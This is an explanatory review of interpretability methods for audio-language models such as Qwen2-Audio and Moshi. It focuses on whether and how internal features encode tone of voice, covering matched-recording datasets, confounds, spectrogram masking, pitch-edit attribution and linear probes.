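# Interpretability methods for audio-language models and the problem of finding features for tone of voice

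## How audio-language models take in speech, and what interpretability looks for

An audio-language model is a language model that accepts recorded sound as well as text. A user can speak a question to it, or supply a recording and ask about it, and the model answers in text or, in some cases, in a synthetic voice. Interpretability is the study of which properties of the input the model's internal numbers encode, and which of those properties affect the answer. Researchers developed most interpretability methods on text models and have since adapted some of them to images. Speech adds a difficulty because the same words can mean different things depending on how a person says them.

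*AR&D* (Faisal, Ta and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with the phrase "I'm fine", which means that the speaker is well when said cheerfully and something close to the opposite when said angrily. Many voice assistants have worked by transcription: one program turns the speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and a third program reads the reply aloud. Both versions of "I'm fine" then reach the language model as the same text. *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024) lists emotion and accent among the information lost in the text step. An audio-language model skips the transcript, so the sound itself reaches the language model in numerical form, though the tone may still not affect the answer.

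### From waveform to answer

Most audio-language models have three parts. A speech encoder turns the sound into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), a projector converts those vectors into the format the language model uses, and the language model produces the answer. *Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the usual design and examines four models, including Qwen2-Audio, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in 2024. Qwen2-Audio is old by late-2026 standards, but researchers still use it because its weights are public. Its documentation is also good enough to trace a sentence through most of the model. Suppose each version of "I'm fine" lasts exactly one second.

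A microphone turns sound into a waveform, a long list of air-pressure readings. According to *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), Qwen2-Audio's software first converts the recording to 16,000 readings per second. It then computes a mel-spectrogram, a picture of how much energy the sound has in each of 128 frequency bands, spaced roughly to match human hearing. Each column covers 25 milliseconds and starts 10 milliseconds after the previous one, so one second of speech yields 100 columns.

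The spectrogram then goes to the speech encoder, which Chu and colleagues started from the encoder of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. Whisper's encoder, described in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), begins with two small convolution layers, filters that slide along the spectrogram and combine each column with its neighbours. The second filter moves two columns at a time, which turns each second's 100 columns into 50 vectors, one for every 20 milliseconds. In the large version of Whisper, each vector has 1,280 numbers and passes through 32 Transformer layers. In each layer, every vector can draw on all the others, so by the end the vector for the middle of "fine" may hold something about the pitch of the whole sentence. Qwen2-Audio adds a pooling layer that merges the vectors in pairs, leaving 25 per second, each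 standing for about 40 milliseconds of sound.

The projector in Qwen2-Audio is a single linear layer. Koduru and colleagues report that it turns each vector of 1,280 numbers into a vector of 4,096. The 25 enlarged vectors and the vectors for any typed words then enter the language model, Qwen-7B, as one sequence. The model generates its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

| Stage in Qwen2-Audio | Items per second of speech | Numbers in each item |
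|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 16,000 | 1 |
| Mel-spectrogram | 100 | 128 |
| Whisper encoder layers | 50 | 1,280 |
| After pooling | 25 | 1,280 |
| After the projector | 25 | 4,096 |
| The same words as typed text, for comparison | about 3 to 4 | 4,096 |

The last row is based on an estimate by Défossez and colleagues for English speech. By that estimate, a second of speech takes up six to eight times as many positions in the language model as its words would. Some vocal properties fit inside one 40-millisecond slice. For example, a voice at 200 vibrations per second completes eight of them in that time. A falling melody or a drawn-out vowel lasts longer than one slice, so the model can detect it only by combining many positions.

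What the model learns to keep depends on its training. Chu and colleagues write the objective as maximising

$$P_\theta\left(x_t \mid x_{<t},\ \mathrm{Encoder}_\phi(a)\right),$$

the probability of the next text token $x_t$, given the tokens before it and the encoded audio $a$; $\theta$ and $\phi$ are the adjustable parameters of the language model and the encoder. Nothing in this expression refers to tone. Keeping the tone pays off only where the correct text depends on it, for instance when the task is to name the speaker's emotion.

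Whisper's original training was narrower still. Radford and colleagues trained it on 680,000 hours of audio, mostly to predict transcripts. A cheerful and an angry "I'm fine" have the same transcript, except perhaps for the punctuation. Whisper did learn to predict punctuation as people typed it, including question marks and exclamation marks, which probably helped the encoder retain some information about intonation. One might still expect an encoder trained this way to discard most of the tone, but researchers have had to test whether it does.

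Chu and colleagues trained Qwen2-Audio for both audio analysis, in which a user supplies a recording and asks about it, and voice chat, in which the user just talks. An angry "I'm fine" can therefore test whether the model labels the anger correctly when asked, and whether its reply takes the anger into account when nobody asks.

### What a voice carries besides words

This extra layer is called paralinguistic information, meaning what a voice conveys beyond the words. Definitions vary. Koduru and colleagues apply the term to prosody, emotion, speaking rate and voice quality, and treat identity, age, gender and accent as a separate layer of biometric signals. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts age and gender as paralinguistic too. The broader definition is more useful for studying model internals, because a speaker's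 age and accent can change the right answer just as anger can.

Prosody, the pattern of pitch, timing and loudness in speech, only partly overlaps with paralinguistic information. Peng and Nuchged (2026) point out in *Represented but Ignored* that prosody carries both linguistic and paralinguistic information. A change of melody can turn a statement into a question without changing a word, a linguistic contrast that print marks with a question mark. Pitch and timing also signal emotion, which is paralinguistic. Age is paralinguistic information that does not depend on prosody, since a listener can often recognise a child from the sound of the voice even when the child speaks in a monotone.

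Four acoustic cues convey most of a speaker's tone of voice. Fundamental frequency, or F0, is the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate, and listeners hear it as pitch. Energy is the strength of the signal, which they hear as loudness. Duration is the length of sounds and pauses, which also determines the speaking rate. Voice quality, or timbre, is what makes a voice sound bright, thin, breathy or hoarse at the same pitch and loudness, and it is reflected in how the energy is spread across frequencies. A whisper is an extreme case, since the vocal folds hardly vibrate and there is almost no F0 to measure.

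No cue corresponds neatly to an emotion. In *The Sound of Emotional Prosody*, Larrouy-Maestri, Poeppel and Pell (2024) reviewed nearly three decades of attempts to match sounds to feelings and concluded that the mapping is still unclear. Rainer Banse and Klaus Scherer started this line of research in 1996 with a study of 14 emotional states and 29 acoustic measurements. Of the 16 most useful measurements, four concerned F0, one speaking rate, one loudness and ten voice quality. Hot anger was linked to a high, bright voice, and sadness to a quiet, thin one. For happiness and cold anger, which are roughly the emotions in the two versions of "I'm fine", the statistical models fitted less well or it was unclear which measurements mattered.

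More recent measurements show the same problem. Major and Chatterjee (2026), in *Acoustic analyses of the RAVDESS corpus of emotional stimuli*, analysed a widely used set of recordings in which 24 actors say two neutral sentences (one is "Kids are talking by the door") in eight tones. Compared with neutral speech, angry and happy speech both typically have higher and more variable pitch, more energy and a faster pace. At the normal level of acted intensity, the angry and happy recordings did not differ significantly in mean F0 for male or female speakers. A unit in a model that responds to angry speech may therefore be responding to high pitch. Testing it on happy speech is the obvious check before calling it an anger unit.

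### Models that answer in speech

Qwen2-Audio takes in speech and produces text. Researchers call such models understanding-only. Speech-to-speech models also produce the voice they answer in. The survey *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025) describes a class of models that learn the joint distribution of speech and text and can generate both. It gives Moshi, from the research laboratory Kyutai, as a notable example.

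Unlike Qwen2-Audio, Moshi takes in speech as discrete codes. Its codec, Mimi, is a network that compresses sound into these codes and can turn them back into sound. Mimi divides a recording into 12.5 frames per second and describes each frame with eight codes, each chosen from a list of 2,048, for a total of 100 codes per second. Défossez and colleagues trained the first code in each frame to imitate the vectors of WavLM, an existing speech model, so that it would mainly capture linguistic content. The other seven hold the acoustic detail needed to rebuild the sound. Tone of voice should be largely in those seven, although the training doesn't guarantee a clean split.

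In Moshi, a large Transformer processes the conversation at 12.5 steps per second, and a small one fills in the codes within each step. Moshi handles the user's speech and its own as two parallel streams, so it can take in sound while talking. It predicts the text of its own speech as it goes but doesn't transcribe the user's, so an angry "I'm fine" reaches it only as sound. The anger can change the reply's words, its tone of voice, or both.

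All this makes Moshi harder to study than Qwen2-Audio. A researcher can ask Qwen2-Audio a question and examine the last position before the answer, which must contain the information that determines the answer. Moshi generates audio continuously, including silence, so it has no single equivalent position. The vector that enters its large Transformer at each step is a sum over both speakers' audio codes and a text token, so the user's voice is mixed with the model's own from the start.

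Some models can be classed as either kind. Koduru and colleagues list Qwen2.5-Omni, a successor to Qwen2-Audio, as a model that generates text and speech jointly. Peng and Nuchged class it as understanding-only, presumably because they examine its language model's answers and not its speech output. It helps to check which part of a model each study examined before comparing results.

### When a model ignores who is speaking

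A child who asks a voice assistant how to use a power drill should get a different answer from an adult who asks in the same words. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight audio models and model variants on 400 requests that would be harmless from an adult, spoken in a child's voice. The audio models had a standing reminder that the right answer might depend on who was speaking and how. GPT-4o-Audio still answered all 400 directly, as it would an adult. The best performer, Gemini-3-Flash, acknowledged the child in 49.3% of cases, by adding a warning or declining. Text models given the same words and a written note that the speaker was a child did so in 92.5% of cases.

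These child voices were synthetic, which calls for some caution, but human annotators recognised the child in 98.5% of the clips they checked. Models handled anger worse than age. When an agitated voice asked about a dangerous tool, no model acknowledged the emotion in more than 20% of cases. Yang and colleagues report still lower figures for children's risky requests, with Qwen2.5-Omni adapting its answer in 7.14% of them and Kimi-Audio in 4.29%. Asking a model for the speaker's age is not a reliable fix either. Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, found that models placed children under 13 above that age in 2.5% to 42.5% of audio responses.

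When a model answers a child as if it were talking to an adult, it may not have registered the child's voice, or it may have registered the voice without this affecting the reply. Wang and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by asking each model directly whether the speaker was a child or an adult. The frontier models could usually tell, which points to the second explanation for those models. However, a direct question tests only behaviour. A model that fails the test may still hold the information, and finding out requires examining its internal representations.

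### Hidden states, features and superposition

A hidden state is the vector a model holds at one layer and one position in the sequence. Koduru and colleagues count 33 layers in Qwen2-Audio's language model, so one second of "I'm fine" produces 825 hidden states (25 positions × 33 layers) for the audio alone. Each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers, so a researcher looking inside the model finds about 3.4 million unlabeled numbers.

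Researchers usually assume, as a working hypothesis, that properties of the input correspond to directions in the space of hidden states. A feature is a direction or unit in the hidden states that responds to one property. For a hidden state $h$ and a direction $w$ of length one, the product $w \cdot h$ measures how far $h$ extends along $w$. If $w \cdot h$ is high for angry recordings and low for cheerful recordings of the same words, $w$ is a candidate for an anger feature.

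The simplest candidate is a neuron, a single coordinate of the vector. Faisal and colleagues use "latent feature" to mean only the output of one neuron.

Studying single neurons often works poorly because many are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated properties. For example, a neuron's value might rise for a raised voice, a barking dog or a slammed door. A researcher could not tell from that value alone which of these was in the recording, and changing it to make the model treat a speaker as angry might also make the model report a dog.

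The standard explanation is superposition, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues worked out in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). In superposition, a network can store more features than it has dimensions because their directions don't have to be perpendicular. For example, a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can hold three at 120 degrees to one another. These three features interfere with one another. When one is active with strength 1, a reading along either of the others gives $\cos 120^\circ = -\tfrac{1}{2}$ instead of 0. The network can tolerate this interference if the features rarely occur together. A space with 4,096 dimensions can hold a great many nearly perpendicular directions, with much less interference between any two.

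The features then no longer correspond to individual neurons, and each neuron takes part in many features. A search for a single "anger neuron" can therefore fail even when the model represents anger well.

### Present, used, or located

To say that a model "represents" anger in the voice is too vague to test. It may mean only that the information is present, so that someone with access to the hidden states could tell angry recordings from cheerful ones. It may mean that the model uses the information, so that changing the part of the hidden state that carries it would change the answer. Or it may mean that a particular feature carries the information and stands for anger rather than loudness or one actor's voice.

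A model's hidden states can contain information that the model doesn't use. Koduru and colleagues could identify which of seven speaking styles a recording used from the hidden states of Qwen2-Audio's language model with 78–80% accuracy. When they asked the model to describe the tone, it was right 19.7% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing.

Peng and Nuchged divide failures similarly. The audio part of a model may lose the cue, the language model may represent the wrong category, or it may represent the right category but fail to express it in the answer. The output alone doesn't distinguish these failures, because in each case the model labels a question as a statement.

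Locating the feature requires the most evidence. A candidate feature for anger has to respond to changes in delivery when the words stay the same. It should stay low for happy speech of the same pitch and loudness, and changing it should change the model's answer. Very few candidates will have passed all three tests.

The tools for these jobs fall into a handful of families, and researchers developed most of them on text-only models:

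- A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on hidden states to test whether a property, such as the speaker's emotion, can be read from them.
- Similarity measures compare the hidden states for two sets of recordings and show how far apart the model keeps them.
- The logit lens applies the model's own output layer to an intermediate hidden state, to see which words it favours at that stage.
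- Activation patching replaces a hidden state from the cheerful recording with the one from the angry recording, to see whether the answer changes.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few active features from a large learned set, in the hope that each feature concerns only one thing.
- Automatic naming uses another model to describe the recordings that activate a feature most, and looks for what the descriptions share.
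- Steering adds a direction to the hidden states, or scales chosen neurons, to push the answer towards a property.
- Some researchers intervene earlier and train a model, or a part added to it, so that voice and words end up in separate features.

### The claim that existing methods miss the voice

In February 2026 Faisal and colleagues, at the University of Adelaide and Dolby Laboratories, wrote that existing interpretability tools "neither account for" paralinguistic cues such as tone and emotion "nor reveal which latent features represent them". They noted that researchers had extended the methods for language models mostly to vision and had left audio underexplored.

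The sentence contains two criticisms: methods built for text don't account for information that the words do not contain, and nobody could point to a feature and show that it carries the difference between a cheerful and an angry "I'm fine". The second is harder to answer. It would still apply if probes found emotion in every layer of every model, because a probe shows that information is present but not which of the model's own features holds it. Faisal and colleagues offered a first answer themselves with a pipeline that finds and names features in Qwen2-Audio, but they left finer paralinguistic features to future work.

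The following sections test the claim step by step against work published since. They start with the choice of recordings, because a feature for anger is hard to tell from a feature for angry words unless the words stay the same while the voice changes.

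## Choosing recordings and finding which parts of them matter

To find out whether a direction in the hidden states represents anger, a researcher needs recordings that differ in anger and in as little else as possible. Text researchers can easily make similarly matched inputs by changing one word, such as "The capital of France is" to "The capital of Spain is". The altered sentence is called a counterfactual because it shows what the model would have answered if one thing had been different. The comparison works because the two sentences have the same length, with the country fourth in both. If copying the hidden state at the fourth position from the Spain run into the France run changes the answer from Paris to Madrid, that state encoded the country.

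### Equal positions, different sounds

Speech rarely allows this. Suppose an actor says "Kids are talking by the door" happily in 2.0 seconds and sadly in 2.6. At Qwen2-Audio's 25 vectors per second, the happy version takes up 50 positions and the sad one 65. Position 40 holds the sound just before 1.6 seconds. If all seven syllables are equally long, that sound belongs to "the" in the happy version and to "by" in the sad one. Copying the hidden state at position 40 would therefore change the word along with the tone.

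The last 15 positions of the sad version have no counterpart, and a typed question that follows the recording starts 15 positions later. Moshi, at 12.5 frames per second, has the same problem, with 25 frames for the shorter recording and 32 or 33 for the longer one. Real speakers also draw out some syllables more than others, so a constant correction wouldn't line the words up exactly.

Some researchers edit only the answer position, because every run has one regardless of the recording's length. Peng and Nuchged did this in Qwen2.5-Omni, using pairs of happy and sad recordings. Inserting the state from a happy recording into the run of a sad one raised the log-odds of "happy" over "sad" (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) by 3.23. The opposite exchange lowered them by 3.17. When they exchanged the states at all positions, the shifts shrank to 1.12 and 1.52. In Microsoft's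 Phi-4-multimodal, exchanging all positions between questions and statements shifted the answer towards "question", whether the inserted states came from a question or a statement. Peng and Nuchged attribute the erratic results to replacing so many states at once, and misaligned sounds may also have contributed.

*Why Can't They Remember?* (2026), a paper on models' memory for sounds from earlier in a conversation, likewise replaces only the last state before the answer. Such an edit shows what has reached the end of the sequence, but not which part of the recording it came from.

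Another option is to stretch or squeeze one recording's sequence of vectors to match the length of the other's. Guta, Yang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Disentangling Linguistic and Paralinguistic Information with Routed Sparse Autoencoders* when they replace the voice part of one recording with another's. They interpolate, making each new vector a weighted average of two neighbouring old ones. In the example above, the 40th vector of the squeezed sad version would come almost entirely from the 52nd vector of the original. They used 250 pairs whose durations differed by at most 10%, a limit the example exceeds. Squeezing also removes the slow tempo, which may be part of why the voice sounded sad.

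A researcher can also replace the audio with silence of the same duration. *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models* (Chen, Huang and Lee, 2026) uses this method to trace how information from the audio reaches the model's answer. The replacement keeps the number of positions the same, but it removes the words and the voice together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

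*From Semantics to Readout* (2026) avoids the problem by keeping the same recording and changing the question, so that the model has to locate a different sound event. All audio positions then match. This is a good way to study how the question affects the model, but it doesn't vary the tone of voice.

### Recordings with the same words

None of these workarounds helps if the recordings themselves differ in more than tone. Matched-content recordings, in which the same words occur in several deliveries, remove the largest difference. Koduru and colleagues write $a(x, e, s)$ for a recording in which speaker $s$ says the words $x$ in style $e$, and compare only pairs of the form

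$$\big(a(x, e_1, s),\ a(x, e_2, s)\big), \qquad e_1 \neq e_2.$$

They drew 31,896 such pairs from Expresso, a set of recordings in which four speakers say the same sentences in several styles. Differences between the two recordings in a pair can't come from the words or the speaker's identity, but they can still come from pitch, loudness or duration.

Pairing recordings only when speaker and transcript both match leaves some without a partner. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) uses this rule. In its sample, 866 of 1,014 recordings from the corpus CREMA-D had a partner, but only 474 of 1,000 from VESUS did. CREMA-D has 12 sentences and VESUS has more than 250 phrases, so a sample of VESUS probably leaves out a recording's partner more often.

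CREMA-D has the most speakers of the matched emotion corpora. Nasr, Ren and Johnson (2025) describe it in *Beyond saliency* as 7,442 clips from 91 actors, each saying the same 12 sentences in up to six emotions. VESUS has only ten actors, but Peng and Nuchged list it as absent from the training data of all four models they studied (Qwen2.5-Omni, Phi-4-multimodal, Audio-Flamingo-3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio). They left out the combinations of DeSTA2.5-Audio with CREMA-D and with the Emotional Speech Dataset (ESD) because that model's training data included both.

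The intonation recordings came from IViE, in which 72 people from six British dialect areas read sentences such as "He is on the lilo" as both a statement and a question. One of its three sentence pairs is "We live in Ealing" and "You live in Ealing?", which a feature that only distinguishes "we" from "you" would separate perfectly without detecting intonation.

*Prosodic ABX* (2026) relaxes the matching further to study word stress. Its speakers read "A permit is required for long stays" and "Some hotels permit smoking", which put the stress on different syllables of "permit". Only the target word can be compared, because the rest of the sentence differs.

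IEMOCAP and MSP-Podcast have no matched words. *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features* (Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues, 2023) describes IEMOCAP as recordings of ten actors playing out scenarios in pairs. MSP-Podcast consists of speech from real podcasts.

| Corpus | Material | Same words in each delivery | Acted or natural | Reported overlap with the four models' training |
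|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expresso | 4 speakers; 7 styles in Koduru and colleagues' study | Yes | Performed | Not checked |
| CREMA-D | 91 actors, 12 sentences, 6 emotions | Yes | Acted | DeSTA2.5-Audio |
| VESUS | 10 actors, over 250 phrases, 5 emotions | Yes | Acted | None |
| IViE | 72 readers, 3 sentence pairs, question or statement | In 2 of 3 pairs | Read aloud | None |
| ESD, English half | 10 speakers, 350 sentences, 5 emotions | Yes | Acted | DeSTA2.5-Audio |
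| IEMOCAP | 10 actors in two-person scenes | No | Acted | Not checked |
| MSP-Podcast | 700 speakers in Guta and colleagues' subset | No | Natural | Not checked |

None of the seven datasets combines matched words with natural emotion, and it's hard to see how one could, since people seldom say the same neutral sentence once in real anger and once in real joy. A feature found on CREMA-D may therefore respond to how actors perform anger.

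Natural recordings pose a different problem because their speech sounds can be harder to identify. Guta and colleagues trained simple recognisers on vectors from the speech model WavLM. The recognisers got 6.1% of speech sounds wrong on LibriSpeech, which consists of read audiobooks, and 28.8% on the natural speech in MSP-Podcast. It seems sensible to look for a feature in matched recordings and then check whether it still responds in natural ones.

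### Confounds, and how each one shows

A confound is anything that varies with tone and could explain a result instead. The most common is wording. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, tested models on the transcript alone, the audio alone and both together. On recordings whose words and tone agree, including some from IEMOCAP and MSP-Podcast, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the emotion in 38.8% of cases from the transcript and 37.6% from the audio. Since it did about as well without hearing the voice, its audio score isn't evidence that it used the voice.

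On neutral sentences from corpora such as CREMA-D and ESD, whose words don't reveal the emotion, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 34.9% from audio, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34.0% from audio, but only 19.8% when it also received the neutral transcript. These are 2025 models, but testing with the transcript alone is still an easy check for newer ones.

Matched words don't remove this confound entirely. Expresso contains lines such as "I am really, really happy", for which all of Koduru and colleagues' models named the same tone in all seven styles. They measured the general tendency with a leakage ratio,

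$$\frac{\mathrm{NMI}(\hat t, x)}{\mathrm{NMI}(\hat t, x) + \mathrm{NMI}(\hat t, e)},$$

where $\hat t$ is the tone the model names and NMI, normalised mutual information, measures from 0 to 1 how much one label reveals about another. A ratio near 1 means that the named tone follows the words, and near 0 that it follows the delivery. Qwen2-Audio scored 0.977 and Qwen2.5-Omni 0.272. The measure leans towards 1 because there are far more sentences than styles. When they sorted the sentences into seven groups to even this out, the ratios fell to 0.787 and 0.020, with the models in the same order.

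Punctuation can also reveal the answer. When Peng and Nuchged gave models the IViE sentences as text for comparison, they removed the punctuation because a question mark would have shown that a sentence was a question.

Results that depend on speaker identity weaken on new voices. Nasr and colleagues trained emotion classifiers on CREMA-D and on TESS, a corpus with only two actresses. The classifiers labelled 63% of test clips correctly on CREMA-D and 99% on TESS, presumably in part because a classifier can learn how each actress performs anger.

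Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, found the same effect inside Moshi while building directions for steering its emotion. When the directions for two emotions came from the same ten speakers, about a third of their apparent similarity was due to the shared voices. Kuli measured this by building one direction from five of the speakers and the other from the remaining five. Researchers usually guard against this effect by testing on speakers absent from training, but Expresso has only four speakers, so testing this way provides little evidence about voices in general.

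Training overlap is harder to detect from results. A model may score better on recordings it was trained on than on others, but the gap could also come from differences in difficulty between corpora. The only reliable check is to consult the list of training data, which companies often don't publish.

A finding from synthetic voices may apply only to the synthesiser that produced them, and probably does if it disappears with a second synthesiser. *Hear2Act* (2026), a benchmark of situations in which tone should change what an assistant does, handles this problem better than most. It checked that the intended difference in delivery survived synthesis before testing the assistants. It also repeated the tests on Qwen2.5-Omni with a second synthesiser, which controls emotion in a different way.

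Silence is a less obvious confound. Kuli scored Moshi's output with emotion2vec+, a widely used emotion classifier, and found that the classifier labels silence as sad. A model that says almost nothing would appear to have become sad, so Kuli scored only clips with at least 1.5 seconds of voiced sound. If audio-language models also label silence as sad, which these results don't establish, replacing a recording with silence would be a poor neutral baseline for questions about sadness.

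### Masking parts of the sound

After choosing suitable recordings, a researcher can use input attribution methods to score how much each part of the input contributes to the model's output. Researchers developed the best-known audio versions of these methods before 2025, mostly for classifiers of environmental sounds and music.

Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024), in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, produce an explanation that a person can listen to. For a recording of a dog barking in a noisy street, the method works as follows:

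1. Software turns the recording into a spectrogram $X$, and the classifier labels it "dog".
2. A second network, the decoder, takes the classifier's internal vectors and produces a mask $M$, a grid of the same size with 1 in the cells to keep and 0 in the rest.
3. The classifier then processes the kept part, $X \odot M$, and the remainder, $X \odot (1-M)$, separately. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication cell by cell.
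4. Training adjusts the decoder until the classifier still says "dog" for the kept part and stops saying it for the remainder. A penalty discourages large masks.
5. Software converts the kept part back into sound, using the original recording's phase (the alignment of its waves in time).

If the mask is good, a listener hears the bark with most of the street removed. To measure how well a mask reflects the classifier's behaviour, Paissan and colleagues use a faithfulness score for recording $n$ and class $c$:

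$$FF_n = f(X_n)_c - f\big(X_n \odot (1 - M)\big)_c.$$

Here $f(\cdot)_c$ is the classifier's score for the class. If "dog" scores 0.9 on the full recording and 0.2 without the masked region, faithfulness is 0.7.

The method averaged 0.20 on ESC-50, a set of 50 kinds of environmental sound, with noise added to the recordings. Grad-CAM, a method from image research, averaged 0.17, and plain gradients averaged 0.05. The classifier gave the same label to the kept part alone in only 42% of cases, so even the best masks often left out sound that the original label depended on.

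*Listen to Interpret* (Parekh, Parekh and colleagues, 2022) builds explanations from recurring sound patterns instead of single cells. It uses non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a spectrogram as a product of two matrices, $X \approx WH$. Each column of $W$ is a spectral pattern, such as the frequencies of an alarm, and each row of $H$ records when that pattern is active and how strongly. A small network predicts $H$ from the classifier's hidden layers. It is trained so that $H$ can both rebuild the input and reproduce the classifier's decision. The patterns that contribute most to the decision become the explanation, so a user can hear the alarm without the dog and the crying baby in the same recording. *Tackling Interpretability in Audio Classification Networks with Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Parekh, Parekh and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to musical instruments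 and to classifiers that have the explanation built in.

An older method, audioLIME, first separates a recording into sources, such as the instruments in a song, then switches sources on and off and records how the model's prediction changes. Parekh and colleagues point out that this requires known, meaningful sources. audioLIME therefore can't switch a speaker's tone on and off, because a single voice has no separate track for its tone.

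### Why a mask can't isolate a rising pitch

Deleting cells of a spectrogram can remove a dog bark, which occupies particular cells, but it can't level a rising pitch, which is a relation between cells. Suppose the last word of a question climbs from 200 to 260 vibrations per second. Leveling the ending would mean moving the energy at 260 and its multiples down to 200 and its multiples. A mask can only delete that energy, which leaves a gap where the vowel was. If the model then stops answering "question", the cause could be the missing rise, the missing vowel, or the gap itself.

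Tempo is even harder to isolate by masking, because almost any short slice of the 2.6-second sentence could also occur in the 2.0-second one. The longer sentence is slower because its sounds last longer, and masking doesn't shorten them.

Masking parts of a speech recording leaves gaps that can themselves affect a model's output. *Listening with Attention* (2026) warns that naive masking can break the continuity of speech over time. If an emotion classifier treats silence as sad, for example, deleting almost any region could raise the sadness score.

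### Changing the voice instead of deleting it

Pastor and colleagues got around this in 2023 by editing the recording. Their method starts with ordinary masking, applied to whole words. It aligns the audio with its transcript, sets the audio for one word to zero and measures how far the probability of the predicted class falls. For "Turn up the bedroom heat", the probability of the predicted action, "increase", fell most when "up" was masked.

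For the voice, they make several altered copies $\tilde x$ of a recording $x$, for instance with the pitch raised by different amounts. They then compute

$$r = f(y = k \mid x) - \frac{1}{|\tilde X|} \sum_{\tilde x \in \tilde X} f(y = k \mid \tilde x),$$

the probability of class $k$ for the original minus its average over the set of copies $\tilde X$. Suppose a classifier gives an angry recording a probability of 0.8 for "angry", and three copies with lowered pitch get 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Their average is 0.5, so lowering the pitch has a relevance of 0.3. Pastor and colleagues treat raising and lowering separately, which also prevents opposite effects from cancelling out. They apply the same formula to speed, background noise and reverberation.

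Their averages for these edits come from a set of spoken commands to household devices. Pitch barely mattered (0.01 to 0.04), speeding up the recording mattered somewhat more (0.06 to 0.13), and noise mattered most (0.35 to 0.69). A command recogniser should behave this way, but these results don't show that the method works where tone matters. They also included emotional speech from IEMOCAP, but the test they report on it is of the word masks, which beat random scores.

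Shifting the pitch moves the whole melody of a sentence up or down without changing its shape. It can therefore test whether a high voice matters, but not whether the rise at the end of a question does, because the rise remains. Testing the rise would require flattening the pitch at the end of the sentence and leaving the rest alone.

Still, this work shows that Faisal and colleagues' claim that existing tools don't account for paralinguistic cues is too broad, since at least one tool had accounted for pitch and speed three years earlier. It doesn't address their complaint about latent features, because it scores properties of the recording rather than anything inside the model.

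### Attribution for speech since 2025

Most recent work on speech has refined the masks. *Echoes of Phonetics* (2025) applies a method called SPES to speech recognition. SPES groups spectrogram cells by energy, so a group may follow one harmonic of the voice. It then perturbs the groups and scores each by its effect on the next token. *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (2025) extends these maps of scores from the spectrogram to the encoder's output. *The Unheard Alternative* (2025) makes them contrastive, to show which regions favoured one word over a given alternative. Contrastive maps should suit tone of voice, because a map for "angry" over "happy" ought to leave out regions that merely make the recording sound like speech.

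*Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) applied the contrastive method to the speaker's gender, as conveyed by the voice. A translator from English into Italian must render "tired" as "stanco" if the speaker is a man and "stanca" if the speaker is a woman. Across the languages and models tested, hiding the 1–20% of the spectrogram with the highest scores changed the gender of the translated word in 37–47% of cases. Those regions clearly influenced the choice, but hiding them usually wasn't enough to change it.

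Nasr and colleagues try to find both which parts of a recording matter for emotion and what those parts sound like. They find the five most important windows of a recording, each 0.15 seconds long, and measure loudness, pitch and roughness inside them. On CREMA-D, the important windows in recordings correctly labelled "angry" had an average loudness of 2.03 sones (a unit of perceived loudness), against 0.19 for "sad".

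Because angry recordings are louder throughout, comparing the important windows with the whole recording is more informative. The results are mixed. In angry speech, the important windows were louder than the recording's average but lower in pitch, although theory links anger to high pitch. For sad speech, the average pitch in the windows works out at about 34 vibrations per second, far below a normal speaking voice. Many of those windows probably contained no voiced sound, which would fit a classifier that associates sadness with quiet gaps. Windows this short also can't capture a slow tempo or the melody of a phrase.

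Even a plausible map may be unreliable. *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* (2026) reports that it's possible to manipulate the maps of audio deepfake detectors without changing the detectors' predictions. Deepfake detection is a different task from recognising emotion, but the paper tested general methods, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation.

Pastor and colleagues' edits may be more useful than any of these maps for finding features inside an audio-language model. A copy with shifted pitch has the same words, speaker and length as the original, so position 40 holds the same syllable in both. This solves the alignment problem for pitch, but the recordings are artificial and change only one component of an emotion. Editing can't solve the problem for tempo, because slower speech always takes up more positions.

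## Testing whether vocal information is present: probes and similarity measures

Masks and edited recordings show how a model's output depends on the sound, but not how the model processes the sound internally. The simplest way to study that processing is with a linear probe. If the probe can recover the speaker's tone from one layer's hidden states on new recordings, information about the tone is still present at that layer.

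### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether layer 20 of a language model distinguishes seven speaking styles. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Run every recording through the model, without changing the model, and save the hidden states at the audio positions of layer 20.
2. Average them over time. A recording with $T$ audio positions and hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_T$ becomes a single vector, $\bar h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t$.
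3. Set aside all the recordings of at least one speaker for testing.
4. Rescale each coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1, using only the training speakers to work out the scale.
5. Train a linear classifier that gives each style $k$ a score $w_k \cdot \bar h + b_k$ and picks the style with the highest score.
6. Measure its accuracy on the held-out speakers, then repeat with other speakers held out, and do the same for every other layer.

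Averaging avoids the alignment problem, because a recording with 50 positions and one with 65 each become a single vector of the same size. Researchers keep the classifier linear because a more powerful one might compute the tone itself from scattered acoustic detail, and its success would then be weaker evidence about the model.

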